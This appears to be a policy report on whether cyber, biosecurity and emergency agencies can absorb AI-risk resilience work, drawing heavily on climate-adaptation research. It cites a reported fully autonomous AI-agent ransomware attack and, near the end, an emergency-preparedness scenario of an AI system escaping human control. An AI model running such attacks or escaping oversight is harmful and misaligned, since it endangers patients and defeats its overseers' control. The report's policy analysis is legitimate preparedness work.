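# Building AI Risk Resilience into Existing Cyber, Biosecurity and Emergency Agencies

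## What it means to build AI resilience into existing agencies

AI resilience is a society's capacity to limit and recover from harm caused by AI systems already in use. Hospital backup systems, fraud warnings and disease surveillance all contribute to it. The term excludes making AI systems themselves safer, which is mostly the job of the companies that build them. A government that wants more resilience can give the work to agencies that already deal with cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and disasters, or set up an office or fund for AI alone. Governments have faced much the same choice over adapting to climate change, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from climate adaptation.

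### A hospital attack and the offices around it

On October 26, 2026, a cyberattack hit the University of New Mexico Health System, which has the state's only burn unit, children's hospital and top-level trauma center. Employees got phone alerts telling them to turn off and unplug every desktop computer (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026). For about two hours ambulances went to other health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe, and outpatient surgery stopped for the rest of the day. The health system also canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics (SecurityWeek, *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*, 2026). Two days later every facility was working again, and the health system had paid no ransom (Greig, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, 2026).

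That attack may not have involved AI, but AI agents can now run attacks like it. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described growing evidence that attackers were using AI tools to assist their operations. By July, The HIPAA Journal's *AI Agent Conducts First Fully Autonomous Ransomware Attack* described an agent that carried out a whole attack, exploiting a vulnerability, stealing credentials, moving through the network and encrypting the files. Researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig, who identified the attack, believe it was the first of its kind. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack, investigated by the security firm Bitdefender, in which a human operator and an AI agent shared the work.

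Ransomware attacks are especially dangerous for hospitals. The Journal of AHIMA, a publication for health-records professionals, cites a 2022 study in which 44.4 percent of identified ransomware attacks on healthcare disrupted care. It also cites a 2026 study that found in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent among patients already admitted when an attack struck.

Several existing offices could help prepare for an AI agent taking down a network like New Mexico's for a week. The national cyber agency could warn hospitals about the vulnerability, the health ministry could require offline copies of patient records, and the regional emergency manager could settle in advance where ambulances go when the only trauma center closes. Someone would also need to know how the attacking agent behaves, which model it runs on and whether the model's developer can cut it off, and possibly none of those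 three offices knows any of this. The American Hospital Association (2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, co-deputy director of the FBI, warned against treating such an event as a computer crime and leaving it to cyber specialists. He said "we're no longer talking about a data crime" once ambulances divert and cancer treatment waits.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines resilience work, which it calls adaptation, by tracing harm through five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In the hospital case, the initial harm is the encrypted network and the impact is the patients who die or go untreated. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or releasing it gradually,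 acts on development and diffusion. Adaptation is what society does about the other three stages, taking as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them.

Adaptive measures come in three types. Avoidance deters the harmful use or makes it harder to attempt, for instance through agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers. Defense lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, for example through AI tools that find and patch weak points or networks through which hospitals share warnings. Remedy limits the harm after an attack succeeds, and Bernardi and colleagues' examples include backup power for hospitals, drills for repairing compromised systems, and compensation. The categories overlap. Bernardi and colleagues class better intrusion detection as avoidance, though a hospital's security staff would probably call it defense, and they accept that a real case can fit the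 scheme in several equally valid ways. The scheme still helps divide up work, because prosecutors, cyber agencies and emergency planners tend to act at different stages of an attack.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons not to put all the effort into safer models. First, the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more actors can afford to build such systems, controlling all of them becomes impractical. Second, safeguards fail, because some developers leave them off and small teams can remove them cheaply. Third, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a filter on virology hinders students and medical researchers.

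Resilience, in their usage, is the capacity to keep adapting, and it consists in running a three-step cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Implement the suitable ones and measure whether they work, which leads back to the first step.

For the hospital, somebody has to notice that AI agents can now run whole intrusions, then compare offline backups with faster patching or with splitting the network into sealed-off parts. They then have to pay for the chosen measure and check that hospitals recover sooner. Climate planners use a similar cycle. Bernardi and colleagues expect the cycle to be harder to follow with AI because the technology moves fast and AI systems often cause harm indirectly.

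Assessing risk requires technical knowledge of AI and access to its developers, while implementing adaptations requires authority over hospitals, power grids and ambulance services, or at least a working relationship with them. Few offices have both. Bernardi and colleagues recommend funding existing institutions to carry out adaptation or new institutions dedicated to it, without favoring either.

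A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cites road safety as a precedent. Seatbelts, airbags, enforced speed limits, public campaigns and changed attitudes to drunk driving caused deaths to start falling around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Those measures involved carmakers, police, legislators and educators, which suggests that resilience can come from many bodies at once, though it does not show that they would have acted without somebody pushing them.

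Some funders define resilience more narrowly. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* separates prevention, response and resilience, and uses resilience only for keeping a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. The aim is to raise the capability an AI system would need to disempower humanity. An agency's ability to restore a hospital network within two days is good evidence of resilience in the broad sense but very little evidence of this narrower kind.

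### Three kinds of host agency

A host agency is an existing cyber, health or emergency body that takes on AI resilience work. Most countries have some version of each, though their names and powers differ.

Cyber agencies protect government networks and advise the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. They publish warnings about newly found vulnerabilities, and they run or coordinate the technical teams that help victims contain an attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does this in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in the United Kingdom. Many of these agencies give advice more than orders. For example, a hospital's regulator or owner usually decides whether it must replace an outdated system.

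Health and biosecurity agencies monitor reports from clinics and laboratories for outbreaks, investigate clusters of disease, advise on vaccination and often stockpile medicine and protective equipment. Biosecurity offices also control dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that handle them. AI would most obviously involve these agencies if someone used a model to help design or spread a disease. But health ministries in many countries also fund, license or inspect hospitals, so they have a role in cases like the one in New Mexico too.

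Emergency-management agencies, called civil protection agencies in much of Europe, prepare for floods, fires, earthquakes and industrial accidents. They issue warnings, organize evacuation and shelter, and coordinate recovery. Most of the work is local, and national bodies provide money and extra help when a disaster is too large for a region to handle. Many agencies practice all-hazards planning, which means they prepare common capabilities, such as warning and evacuation, for use in any kind of emergency. An AI incident would in principle be one more hazard. But these agencies seldom employ specialists in every hazard, so they call on engineers, doctors or chemists as the event requires.

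### Direct and indirect commitment

Research on climate adaptation distinguishes two ways of organizing such work by their source of political support. A dedicated program is a body or fund with its own mandate, staff and money for one objective. It depends on direct commitment, which means that politicians put the issue itself on their agenda, treat it as a main goal and fund it. Mainstreaming adds the new objective to the policies, budgets and routines of existing agencies. It depends on indirect commitment, which means that the objective relies on political support for something else. For example, if a minister has no interest in AI but cares about a patient-safety campaign, an official who wants hospitals to prepare for AI-run attacks can present the measures as part of that campaign.

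Dedicated programs are likely to move quickly. Politicians who have announced a goal answer for it in public, so they press officials to clear obstacles. One office is responsible for both the problem and the budget, which reduces negotiation, and new money lets it hire and experiment without taking resources from colleagues. Speed also carries a risk, because a politician who needs something to show before the next election may prefer a visible project to a useful one.

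Mainstreamed work is likely to progress erratically because it depends on particular officials (the literature calls them institutional entrepreneurs) who spot openings, recruit allies in other departments and reframe the objective whenever priorities change. If such a person leaves, colleagues may return to their old routines. Money is another obstacle, because existing budgets are often earmarked in ways that prevent even willing staff from using them for anything new. The advantage of mainstreaming is that officials weigh the new objective against the others they serve, and may reject a measure for good reasons. Staff of a dedicated program tend to judge it by whether it delivered what it promised. These are expected tendencies, which researchers illustrated with the Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam, and real arrangements often blur the distinction between the two approaches.

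The climate literature distinguishes five mainstreaming strategies, plus an "add-on" strategy that amounts to a dedicated program within an existing organization.

| Strategy | What changes | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic | The agency's own projects and services | A cyber agency adds AI-run intrusions to the security tests it already offers hospitals |
| Managerial | Job descriptions, internal structure, staffing and budgets | A health agency makes AI-assisted biological threats part of its outbreak analysts' duties |
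| Inter-organisational | Cooperation with other departments and outside bodies | Cyber, health and emergency offices set up a joint group with AI developers to share incident reports |
| Regulatory | Plans, procedures, rules and laws | A health ministry makes a tested plan for AI-run attacks a condition of a hospital's license |
| Directed | Instructions and support from a higher authority | A cabinet orders all three agencies to prepare for AI incidents and pays for the extra staff |
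| Add-on | A separate project outside the agency's core aims | An emergency agency opens an AI incident unit with its own budget |

Directed mainstreaming falls between the two approaches. The work stays in the host agency, but a higher authority orders and funds it, so it no longer depends on volunteers. An order without funding is weaker, a distinction that matters when reading government announcements such as the 2025 US AI Action Plan, which gave existing agencies several AI security tasks. Every strategy in the table can also produce policy outputs, such as plans, rules or working groups, without policy outcomes, the concrete measures meant to follow from them. A hospital that has rehearsed a week without its network is an example of an outcome. Researchers who reviewed 140 cases of climate mainstreaming counted outputs and outcomes separately.

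### The case for existing institutions and the case for AI bodies

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, comes closest to arguing that existing crisis institutions mainly need better plans and clear powers. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that some failures will get past any safety device in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. AI agents are entering such systems, so Jackson expects disruptive incidents to become routine. State and local emergency managers will have to deal with many of them, whether or not anyone has assigned them the job, because governments already turn to those managers for incidents of most sizes and causes. Where the effects resemble a familiar power cut or fire, much of the existing capability carries over.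 Jackson recommends widening plans and exercises, finding out where AI is in use locally, keeping fallback communications and checking in advance whether responders have the legal authority to act.

Jackson notes that most resilience measures work even if nobody knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or a malfunctioning agent caused the damage. Finding out can delay other responses for a long time. Founders Pledge adds that preventing the release of dangerous systems takes deep technical knowledge of AI, while resilience can build on established crisis management practices.

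However, Jackson does not claim that plans and mandates are enough. After an AI-caused blackout, for example, clearing trees from power lines would not help, and responders might have to shut down the AI system destabilizing the grid. Firefighters clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but their authority to cut off a data center that may be running a harmful agent is much less certain. Jackson warns that working out what to switch off could take too long during a disaster unless responders and local AI firms have prepared together.

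The case for bodies built around AI is strongest here. The British policy institute Chatham House wants to give AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, formal roles in crisis response. It would also have their international network host rapid-response teams of technical experts. Chatham House argues that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, which governments need to coordinate a response. The institutes already have agreements with leading developers and run joint tests with one another, so they have information that other public bodies lack. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that new institutions could also look for weaknesses in society that AI could exploit, before an attacker finds them.

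Chatham House also offers evidence for the other side. It reviews the WannaCry ransomware attack, the global financial crisis and COVID-19, and finds that crises seldom produce new mechanisms and more often bring existing ones into use. That favors whatever a government has built beforehand, whether a cyber agency or an AI institute. None of the three was an AI crisis, and Chatham House says its own proposal would require politicians to settle the institutes' rivalries with other agencies and secure the institutes' legitimacy and funding.

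The disagreement is only about how much of the response to an AI incident depends on the incident's effects and how much on its cause. Responders can reroute ambulances without knowing anything about machine learning, but they may need a great deal of that knowledge, at short notice, to stop an AI agent that is still moving from one hospital to the next.

### Three claims to test

Supporters of shared institutions promise co-benefits, meaning that a measure against AI harm also reduces other losses, or the reverse. Jackson points out that stronger biosecurity would help against natural disease even if no AI-designed pathogen ever appeared. Such benefits are plausible but easy to overcount. Only benefits that would not have occurred without the new decision or money should count, a condition known as additionality. Offline backups that a hospital would have bought anyway fail this condition,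 but a recovery drill held because AI resilience funding paid for it meets the condition, and its value in an ordinary computer failure counts too.

Critics of mainstreaming expect dilution, in which the new objective loses attention, staff or money to the host agency's older ones. A cyber agency with a backlog of conventional intrusions may adopt an AI strategy and then assign nobody to carry it out. A count of adopted strategies would miss this, so evaluators need to look at hours worked, money spent and measures in place, and compare them where possible with what a dedicated program achieved on a similar budget.

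Funding durability is the share of a program's money that still reaches its purpose after several budget cycles. Either regular agency funding or an earmark could plausibly improve it. Money in a host agency's regular budget has no separate line for a government seeking savings to cut, but managers can redirect it without anyone outside the agency noticing. An earmark, which limits money by law to a named purpose, prevents this redirection, but it also gives the program its own budget line, which a later legislature can delete.

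## What climate adaptation shows about adding a new risk to existing policy

The idea of mainstreaming climate adaptation dates from a 2002 United Nations summit in Johannesburg. Governments have since tried it in city planning, water management, public health and disaster preparation, and researchers have studied the results. Their studies provide the most evidence on dilution, some on whether funding lasts, and almost none on the size of co-benefits, because they counted plans and projects rather than floods prevented or lives saved.

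### Plans and measures in 140 cases

Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues carried out the broadest review, *Mainstreaming climate adaptation* (2017). At the end of 2016 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and selected 87 peer-reviewed papers that reported actual attempts at mainstreaming. The papers covered 140 cases, about three-quarters of them at national or local level. Seventy-one cases were in Europe, 51 in developing countries and 18 in other developed countries.

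Nearly all the cases (98 percent) led to policy outputs, but only 51 percent led to policy outcomes. Outcomes included heatwave plans and continuity plans as well as embankments and early-warning systems, so the 51 percent figure probably overstates how often conditions changed in practice. By the same standard, a hospital's plan for a week without computers would count as an outcome even if nobody had rehearsed it.

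Runhaar and colleagues also rated the outputs and outcomes as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They had no measurements of their own, so they relied on the descriptions of results in each paper. They rated outputs higher than outcomes. European cases accounted for 70 percent of the outputs rated effective but only 52 percent of all outputs. Europe had no such advantage in outcomes, which were mostly only partly effective in every group of countries. The reviewers suspect that governments everywhere struggle to turn pilot projects into permanent practice.

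The strategies that governments chose may help explain the gap. Regulatory mainstreaming appeared in 86 percent of cases, managerial mainstreaming in 73 percent, cooperation between departments and with outside bodies in 54 percent, and directed mainstreaming in 37 percent. The count excludes programmatic mainstreaming because a changed project is both the strategy and its outcome, so the two could not be separated.

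Governments did better when they combined strategies. Among the cases with effective outputs, governments had changed rules, management and cooperation together in 82 percent of those in crisis management, 90 percent in environmental and natural resources management, 74 percent in urban planning and 65 percent in water management. However, these figures concern the quality of plans, and too few governments used a single strategy for the reviewers to tell which contributes most.

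### Drivers, barriers and the question of money

The review also lists how often the papers named each of 32 factors as a help or a hindrance. The table gives the most frequent factors and a few others that matter for the choice between host agencies and dedicated programs.

| Factor | Times named as a help | Times named as a hindrance |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | 31 | 12 |
| Cooperation with private actors | 25 | 11 |
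| Leadership or policy entrepreneurs | 23 | 1 |
| Focusing events, such as a flood | 22 | 1 |
| Subsidies from higher levels of government | 21 | 12 |
| Framing the issue to fit the host's objectives | 21 | 5 |
| Coordination between departments | 17 | 18 |
| Formal requirements to make adaptation plans | 15 | 6 |
| Information or guidance | 14 | 18 |
| Access to knowledge and expertise | 11 | 16 |
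| Financial resources | 5 | 27 |
| Staff | 4 | 16 |
| Clarity about who is responsible | 4 | 12 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 12 |
| Conflicting interests | 0 | 16 |

These are counts of how often researchers mentioned each factor, not measures of how large its effect was. Lack of money was the hindrance they mentioned most. Runhaar and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which a plan never led to any measures. Poor coordination between departments was the most frequent barrier there, closely followed by lack of money. Unclear mandates, conflicting interests and old routines also ranked high.

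Yet the reviewers conclude that the gap between plans and measures is not mainly due to a lack of knowledge or money, and that governments should first look at their internal structures and ways of working together. The counts support this conclusion about knowledge, since expertise and guidance were not among the prominent barriers in the stalled cases, but they suggest that money matters more than the reviewers conclude. The reviewers' own advice is that national or international authorities should set stricter requirements, provided they also supply enough resources.

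The review's emphasis on political commitment has a similar weakness. The review attributes the gap partly to a lack of sustained commitment from higher levels of government, but political factors other than conflicting interests seldom came up in the stalled cases. Directed mainstreaming was also less common than other strategies among the cases with effective outputs, which the review explains by its rarity overall. The review does not test whether orders with money attached work better than voluntary effort, though it is reasonable to expect that they would.

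"Lack of financial resources" can mean that a city has no money for adaptation, or that its staff can't use the money it has because it is earmarked for something else, or they assume it is. The second is partly an organizational problem, which would explain why researchers kept hearing about money while the reviewers saw a structural problem. Events in Amsterdam fit this explanation well.

### Rotterdam builds a water plaza

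In a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *How mainstream is mainstreaming?*, Uittenbroek (2014) compared Rotterdam and Amsterdam using policy documents and 28 interviews with officials. The two cities have the same legal powers and face comparable flood risks. Between 2010 and 2014, Rotterdam mostly took the dedicated approach, while Amsterdam mostly used mainstreaming.

Rotterdam started a citywide climate program in 2008 to halve carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 levels by 2025, become fully "climate-proof" by the same year, and strengthen its economy. Officials presented adaptation to the city's politicians as a business opportunity, because a port that protected itself from flooding could sell its expertise abroad. The politicians put adaptation on their agenda in 2010. The program's budget was 30 million euros, including 20 million for physical pilot projects, but it had to cover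 work on emissions as well as adaptation. A new climate bureau held the money and was responsible for results.

The city soon got green roofs, a floating pavilion and a draft adaptation strategy. It also wanted to be the first city with a water plaza, a public square that stores rainwater during a downpour and serves as a playground or meeting place when dry. The first attempt failed because the planners had disregarded what the neighborhood wanted. By then the city had prominently promised a plaza and received European funding, so the next attempt had to succeed. "I had one task and that was to realize a water plaza," the project manager told Uittenbroek. The city picked two new sites more because it could build there fast than because they were prone to flooding or needed storage.

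A manager in the maintenance department said that the plaza had no clear plan or budget for upkeep, and that the responsible alderwoman (a member of the city's executive) wanted a success before her term ended. This is one official's account, from the department that would have to pay for repairs. The choice of sites is better evidence of the same problem.

Many officials also did not know whether the adaptation strategy was a guideline or overruled what their departments had already adopted. The water department had a plan that partly overlapped with the strategy, and the planning department had written climate goals into its own documents.

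The climate bureau kept its original form for only about four years, even though the city's leaders had made adaptation a main goal. In 2012 it became the Program Bureau of Sustainability, which carried on its tasks, although Uittenbroek writes elsewhere in the thesis that the city closed its climate department in 2013. Officials in a focus group doubted that adaptation would get another budget, because political attention was moving to social and economic problems. They thought the existing departments should take over the work, but that a small group of people would still have to drive it.

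### Amsterdam tries to change a street

Amsterdam's politicians did not put adaptation on their agenda. The alderman for planning, climate and energy concentrated on emissions, and saw no need for a political fight over water management because everybody already agreed it was important. The city provided no extra staff or money for adaptation between 2010 and 2014, though some of its 10 million euros for green spaces went to subsidies for green roofs. One official remarked in a focus group, "I can only spend 2 percent of my time on it," but nobody measured the hours spent across the city.

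A few officials in the planning and water departments pushed the issue anyway. They wrote a document on keeping the city waterproof, mainly because a national program on water safety had left Amsterdam out. The city's plan for 2040 required denser building to come with more green space, open water or other storage, because it would strain the water system. The water company and one of the city's districts also started a program to let streets absorb or hold rain instead of sending it all into sewers. They wanted to do this during ordinary street maintenance, partly to show that the usual resources were enough.

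They tried three times from 2012 on. On Stephensonstraat, they planned permeable paving above an underground tank, costing about 50,000 euros more than the traditional design. An office development next to the street moved faster than their planning, and the street got an ordinary sewer. The second attempt was on Burmanstraat, which was due to be dug up anyway, though its problem was groundwater, not rain. It got raised curbs and a W-shaped surface that can hold 170 cubic meters of water, which then drains into the sewer as before. The third attempt covered Betondorp, a small neighborhood that needed new sewers. The district and the water company added their own money, and by the end of 2013 they had plans for four greener squares, rain gardens and green roofs on sheds. They had not made a final decision when Uittenbroek finished the research.

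The obstacles were ordinary problems of budget and responsibility. The water company's income from sewage levies was for sewers, and a manager there said it could not "just be spent on fun projects." By custom the company worked below ground and the district above it, so neither was responsible for permeable paving, which is both a road surface and a drain. They eventually split the maintenance, but the company's budget holder said the company had neither the equipment nor the money for its share. The budget holder was also reluctant to pay for a pilot project because the district might then expect the company to pay every time. That fear was realistic, since a project manager in the district thought water was the water company's business.

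Unwillingness to act on climate change was not the main obstacle. Uittenbroek asked officials in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague to sort 48 statements from −5 (most disagree) to 5 (most agree), and found three typical patterns of opinion. In all three patterns, officials agreed that their city had to anticipate climate change (scores of 5, 3 and 5) and disagreed that uncertainty about the risks was a reason to do nothing (−4, −3 and −3). But they also disagreed that their own department should be mainly responsible for climate-proofing public space (−2, −5 and −2).

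Rotterdam built quickly but may have put some projects in the wrong place, while Amsterdam considered its options more carefully and built little. The thesis does not compare how much flooding each city avoided or what each cubic meter of storage cost, so it cannot show which approach gave better value. It does show that Amsterdam's most promising attempt was the one with extra money, a feature of the dedicated approach.

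### Climate plans in 885 cities

Between November 2016 and August 2017, Reckien, Salvia and colleagues searched for climate plans in 885 cities across the 28 countries then in the European Union. In *Dedicated versus mainstreaming approaches in local climate plans in Europe* (2019), they reported finding adaptation plans in 321 cities, or 36 percent. Of these cities, 229 had dedicated plans and 92 had mainstreamed adaptation into other plans. About half of the mainstreamed plans were broad documents, such as development or sustainability plans, and the rest were flood or heatwave plans that took account of climate change.

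Dedicated plans therefore seem more than twice as common as mainstreamed ones, but the method exaggerates the difference. The researchers recorded one plan per city and looked for a dedicated plan first, so a city with both kinds counted as dedicated. They think this slightly underestimates mainstreaming. By far the largest group of cities had no adaptation plan that the researchers could find.

Flood planning shows that a new risk can be left out even when a suitable document already exists. A European directive requires flood-risk planning and expects governments to consider climate change in it, but only a fraction of the cities on larger rivers did so. In the Czech Republic, every river city in the sample had a flood plan, and none considered climate change. Requiring a dedicated plan can fail too. French law required such plans, but only about 55 percent of the French cities in the sample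 had one that covered adaptation, and some covered it so thinly that the researchers wondered whether to count them.

Reckien and colleagues recommend a "dual track," in which a city writes a dedicated adaptation plan and also builds adaptation into its other policies, either at the same time or later. They base this partly on the European Union's experience with funds for cities. Between 2007 and 2013, the Union tried to include urban goals in its general regional spending, and those goals became blurred. In the next period, it gave them a significant budget of their own. Reckien and colleagues also cite a study of American local governments, in which narrowly focused climate plans involved more planning agencies and land-use policies than broad sustainability plans did. This is surprising because broad plans are supposed to be better at integrating with other policies. But Reckien and colleagues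 studied only documents, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that either kind of plan makes cities less vulnerable.

A 2016 study by Persson, Eckerberg and Nilsson examined 25 years of Swedish attempts to build environmental goals into other policy. Runhaar and colleagues cite it for the risk that an issue loses visibility and attention when it has no specialized institutions or funds of its own.

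### Closer studies since 2020

*Implementing climate change adaptation through mainstreaming at the local level* (Baack, Özerol and colleagues, 2024) lists every climate adaptation step that two mid-sized Dutch cities, Enschede and Zwolle, took between 2011 and 2022. Enschede took 40 steps, 19 of which were dedicated to adaptation or gave it priority over other goals. Zwolle took 35, 25 of which combined adaptation with something else.

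Enschede and Zwolle each put adaptation measures into nine projects. In Enschede, three of these were dedicated to adaptation and three gave it priority, mostly as part of a program for eleven places that flooded in heavy rain. The city had finished work in seven of the eleven by the end of the study. Zwolle had only one dedicated project. In the other eight, it added adaptation measures to work such as a new housing development and the repaving of residential streets. Baack and colleagues suggest that Enschede's approach may get projects built faster, but that a city may find it easier to sustain adaptation as part of ordinary planning and maintenance. Enschede moved toward including adaptation in this ordinary work in later years.

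Having the same number of projects does not mean the two cities are equally protected, because a project can be a single street or the rebuilding of a stream through the city. Neither city consistently monitored and evaluated its projects, so the researchers could not compare results further. None of these studies comes closer to comparing the outcomes of the two approaches.

Enschede and Zwolle both eventually paid for adaptation with sewage fees. In 2014, Enschede began to manage its water budget according to risk, which allowed it to use the fees this way, and Zwolle followed more recently. A year or so before Enschede's change, managers in Amsterdam had treated the same kind of money as off-limits. Uittenbroek noted at the time that Dutch law gave cities some freedom in how they dealt with rainwater, and that officials might be reading their responsibilities too strictly. This gives some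 support to the claim that organization matters more than money, at least where a host agency already has a large budget for a related purpose.

The comparison also shows a kind of dilution that a count of projects would miss, in which the host agencies took on the part of the new problem most like their old one. Dutch policy names heat, drought and two kinds of flooding as the climate risks to prepare for. In both cities the water department had a leading role, and most of the effort went into flooding from heavy rain. Planted areas helped a little with heat and drought, but neither city did much about those risks in other fields, such as health. Enschede started to address them only after a 2018 national plan required every Dutch municipality to assess its vulnerabilities.

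*Mechanisms influencing mainstreaming* looked at why individual measures drop out of a project, so its scale is much smaller. 

*Mechanisms influencing mainstreaming of adaptation in spatial development* (2022) draws on interviews with five officials about neighborhood renewal in Utrecht, Nieuwegein and Houten. Utrecht had a written norm for the number of parking spaces, but adaptation was an ambition without a clear policy framework. An official explained that the parking norm took priority when space or money ran short. In Nieuwegein, departments rejected wood-chip paths and grass paving because they did not fit the city's design handbook or maintenance standards.

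All three projects were pilots with national subsidies, so ordinary projects probably face at least as much difficulty. In Nieuwegein and Houten, a national grant let project staff try expensive measures, including pop-up flood defenses, without the approval of other departments. The same national program paid for the research, and five interviews are weak evidence for general conclusions. But the account matches what happened in Betondorp, where outside routines changed once somebody brought extra money.

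*Mainstreaming climate change adaptation into urban planning* (Liss, Wannewitz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider literature and concludes that mainstreaming is still uncommon in practice. One of its examples is Ho Chi Minh City, which kept building in low-lying districts even though researchers had projected that a one-meter rise in sea level would flood nearly 60 percent of its built-up area if it expanded as planned. Planned expansion accounted for more of the new exposure to flooding than the rising sea did. A planning department whose main task is growth can add to the risk it is supposed to reduce. The paper also describes a growing debate about whether mainstreaming is the best approach, with critics arguing that it reinforces old habits when a problem calls for new ones.

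### How much weight the evidence can bear

The main weakness of this literature is that it has no control groups. Nobody has calculated an equivalent of the 51 percent figure for dedicated programs, so it doesn't show that mainstreaming fails more often than they do. Dedicated programs also produce plans that are never carried out. Reckien and colleagues found 229 dedicated plans but did not track whether any led to construction. Only 12 of the 87 papers in the review by Runhaar and colleagues reported on experience with both approaches, and some of those describe combinations of the two rather than comparing them, such as German towns that used climate funding to hire adaptation officers.

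The selection of cases is also a problem. Researchers tend to study mainstreaming where a government has visibly attempted it, usually by adopting a plan, so it is not surprising that 98 percent of cases had outputs. Agencies that ignored the issue are probably missing from the review. Timing may bias the results in the other direction, because some cases may have been studied too early. Enschede took its first steps in 2011, but neither it nor Zwolle started building anything until 2015, so a researcher who visited in 2014 would have recorded plans without measures.

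Half of the reviewed cases are European, and the most detailed ones come from the Netherlands, which has strong water authorities and a long history of flood control. Liss and colleagues see the same concentration on rich countries in the wider literature. The Dutch studies are also not fully independent of the review, because Runhaar helped supervise the thesis of Uittenbroek, who co-authored the review.

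Despite these objections, the gap between plans and measures appears in both the large review and the close studies, and interviewees explained in detail how it arises. A count of adopted plans therefore overstates what a government has done. The evidence is too weak to conclude that a dedicated program with the same money would have done more.

### What carries over to AI

Of the lessons from climate adaptation, the one about shared responsibility applies best to AI risk. In a case like the attack on the New Mexico hospital, a cyber agency, a health ministry and an emergency manager would share responsibility. Like the Dutch departments, each could sincerely agree that someone should prepare for AI-run attacks but think that others should do most of it. The parking norm suggests that a binding requirement would help. Despite competing demands, a hospital is more likely to have a tested backup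 if its license requires one than if a national strategy includes a sentence about AI.

Climate adaptation and AI risk also both involve uncertainty about the risk. The review found that uncertainty often hindered adaptation, but the Dutch officials did not accept it as an excuse, and their main obstacles were money and responsibility. Host agencies may also choose the familiar part of AI risk, as the water departments chose flooding. A cyber agency would probably deal with intrusions first and could easily neglect an AI system that causes damage without breaking into anything.

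AI risks change much faster than climate risks, which is a serious difference. Four years between a first plan and a first project may be tolerable when the danger grows over decades. With AI, only five months passed between February's international warning about attackers' AI tools and the report of a fully autonomous ransomware attack. A host agency that learned at Enschede's pace would be preparing for attacks that had already changed. Baack and colleagues found that neither city they studied checked whether its measures would still work in a warmer climate, and the same omission would matter much sooner with AI. However, officials would have more opportunities to add something new to routine work, because hospitals update software and procedures far more often than cities dig up streets, which may happen only once in several decades.

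Unlike rain, attackers also respond to defenses, so better protection at some hospitals may lead them to pick others. Putting a measure in place at half of the hospitals could then achieve less than half of the benefit of covering them all. The gap between planned measures and those put in place may therefore do more harm for AI risk than for flooding.

The other large difference is that a few companies develop the most capable AI systems. In the climate review, cooperation with private actors was the second most common factor that helped, but in cities this usually involves many property owners. In the three Dutch renewal projects, residents and housing corporations did little. An AI developer may be able to cut off an AI agent that is carrying out an attack, whereas no company can stop a rainstorm. This strengthens the case for a public body that knows the developers well, but the climate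 literature contains little guidance on how such a body should work with host agencies. The difference may shrink if cheaper training and easily removed safeguards put more systems beyond any developer's control.

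## Which AI harms existing agencies can already handle, and what the overlap is worth

An agency rarely handles every part of a harm, as the attack on the New Mexico hospitals showed. A government can therefore ask which of the jobs created by an AI incident people already do, and then estimate what it gains by using those people. It makes little sense to ask whether a cyber agency or a health ministry can handle AI attacks in general.

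### Breaking a harm into functions

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this. It works through three scenarios for the US federal government. In the first, an AI system that has taken over much of its developer's research escapes human control. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. In the third, people use a publicly released model to develop a biological weapon. For each, the paper examines whether officials would detect the threat, tell someone senior enough to act, and respond in time.

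They saw gaps at every stage. Employees of AI companies would probably notice the first signs of danger, but the companies had to tell the government only certain things, such as safety test results. They did not have to report a worrying ability that an engineer found outside a formal test. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not see why an AI system that speeds up AI research is a security problem. The government also had few plans for such events, and the national preparedness report omitted AI risk.

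Some of the remedies that Wasil and colleagues proposed would strengthen existing agencies. For example, the government could put staff with AI training on an existing hotline, such as the FBI's center for internet crime complaints. Others would create something new, above all an AI emergency preparedness office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, keep in touch with developers and alert the president. They modeled this office on the White House office for pandemic preparedness.

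The exercise covers only imagined, extreme events. Its cyber scenario is the theft of a model, so it offers little guidance on an attack that uses a model against a hospital. It is also partly out of date, because the reporting duties it describes came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government has to repeat the mapping because a function that an agency covers now may be left without one within a year.

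Three stages are also too few for dividing work among agencies. "Response" alone takes in cutting off an AI agent, treating patients and rebuilding a network, which are jobs for different people. Eight functions separate the work better:

- **Foresee:** estimate what AI systems will soon make possible and who would suffer.
- **Detect:** notice that an attack or failure has begun.
- **Attribute:** find out who or what is causing it.
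- **Warn:** tell the people who can protect themselves or others.
- **Contain:** stop the harm from spreading.
- **Treat:** care for the people it has hurt.
- **Restore:** bring services back.
- **Learn:** work out what went wrong and change practice.

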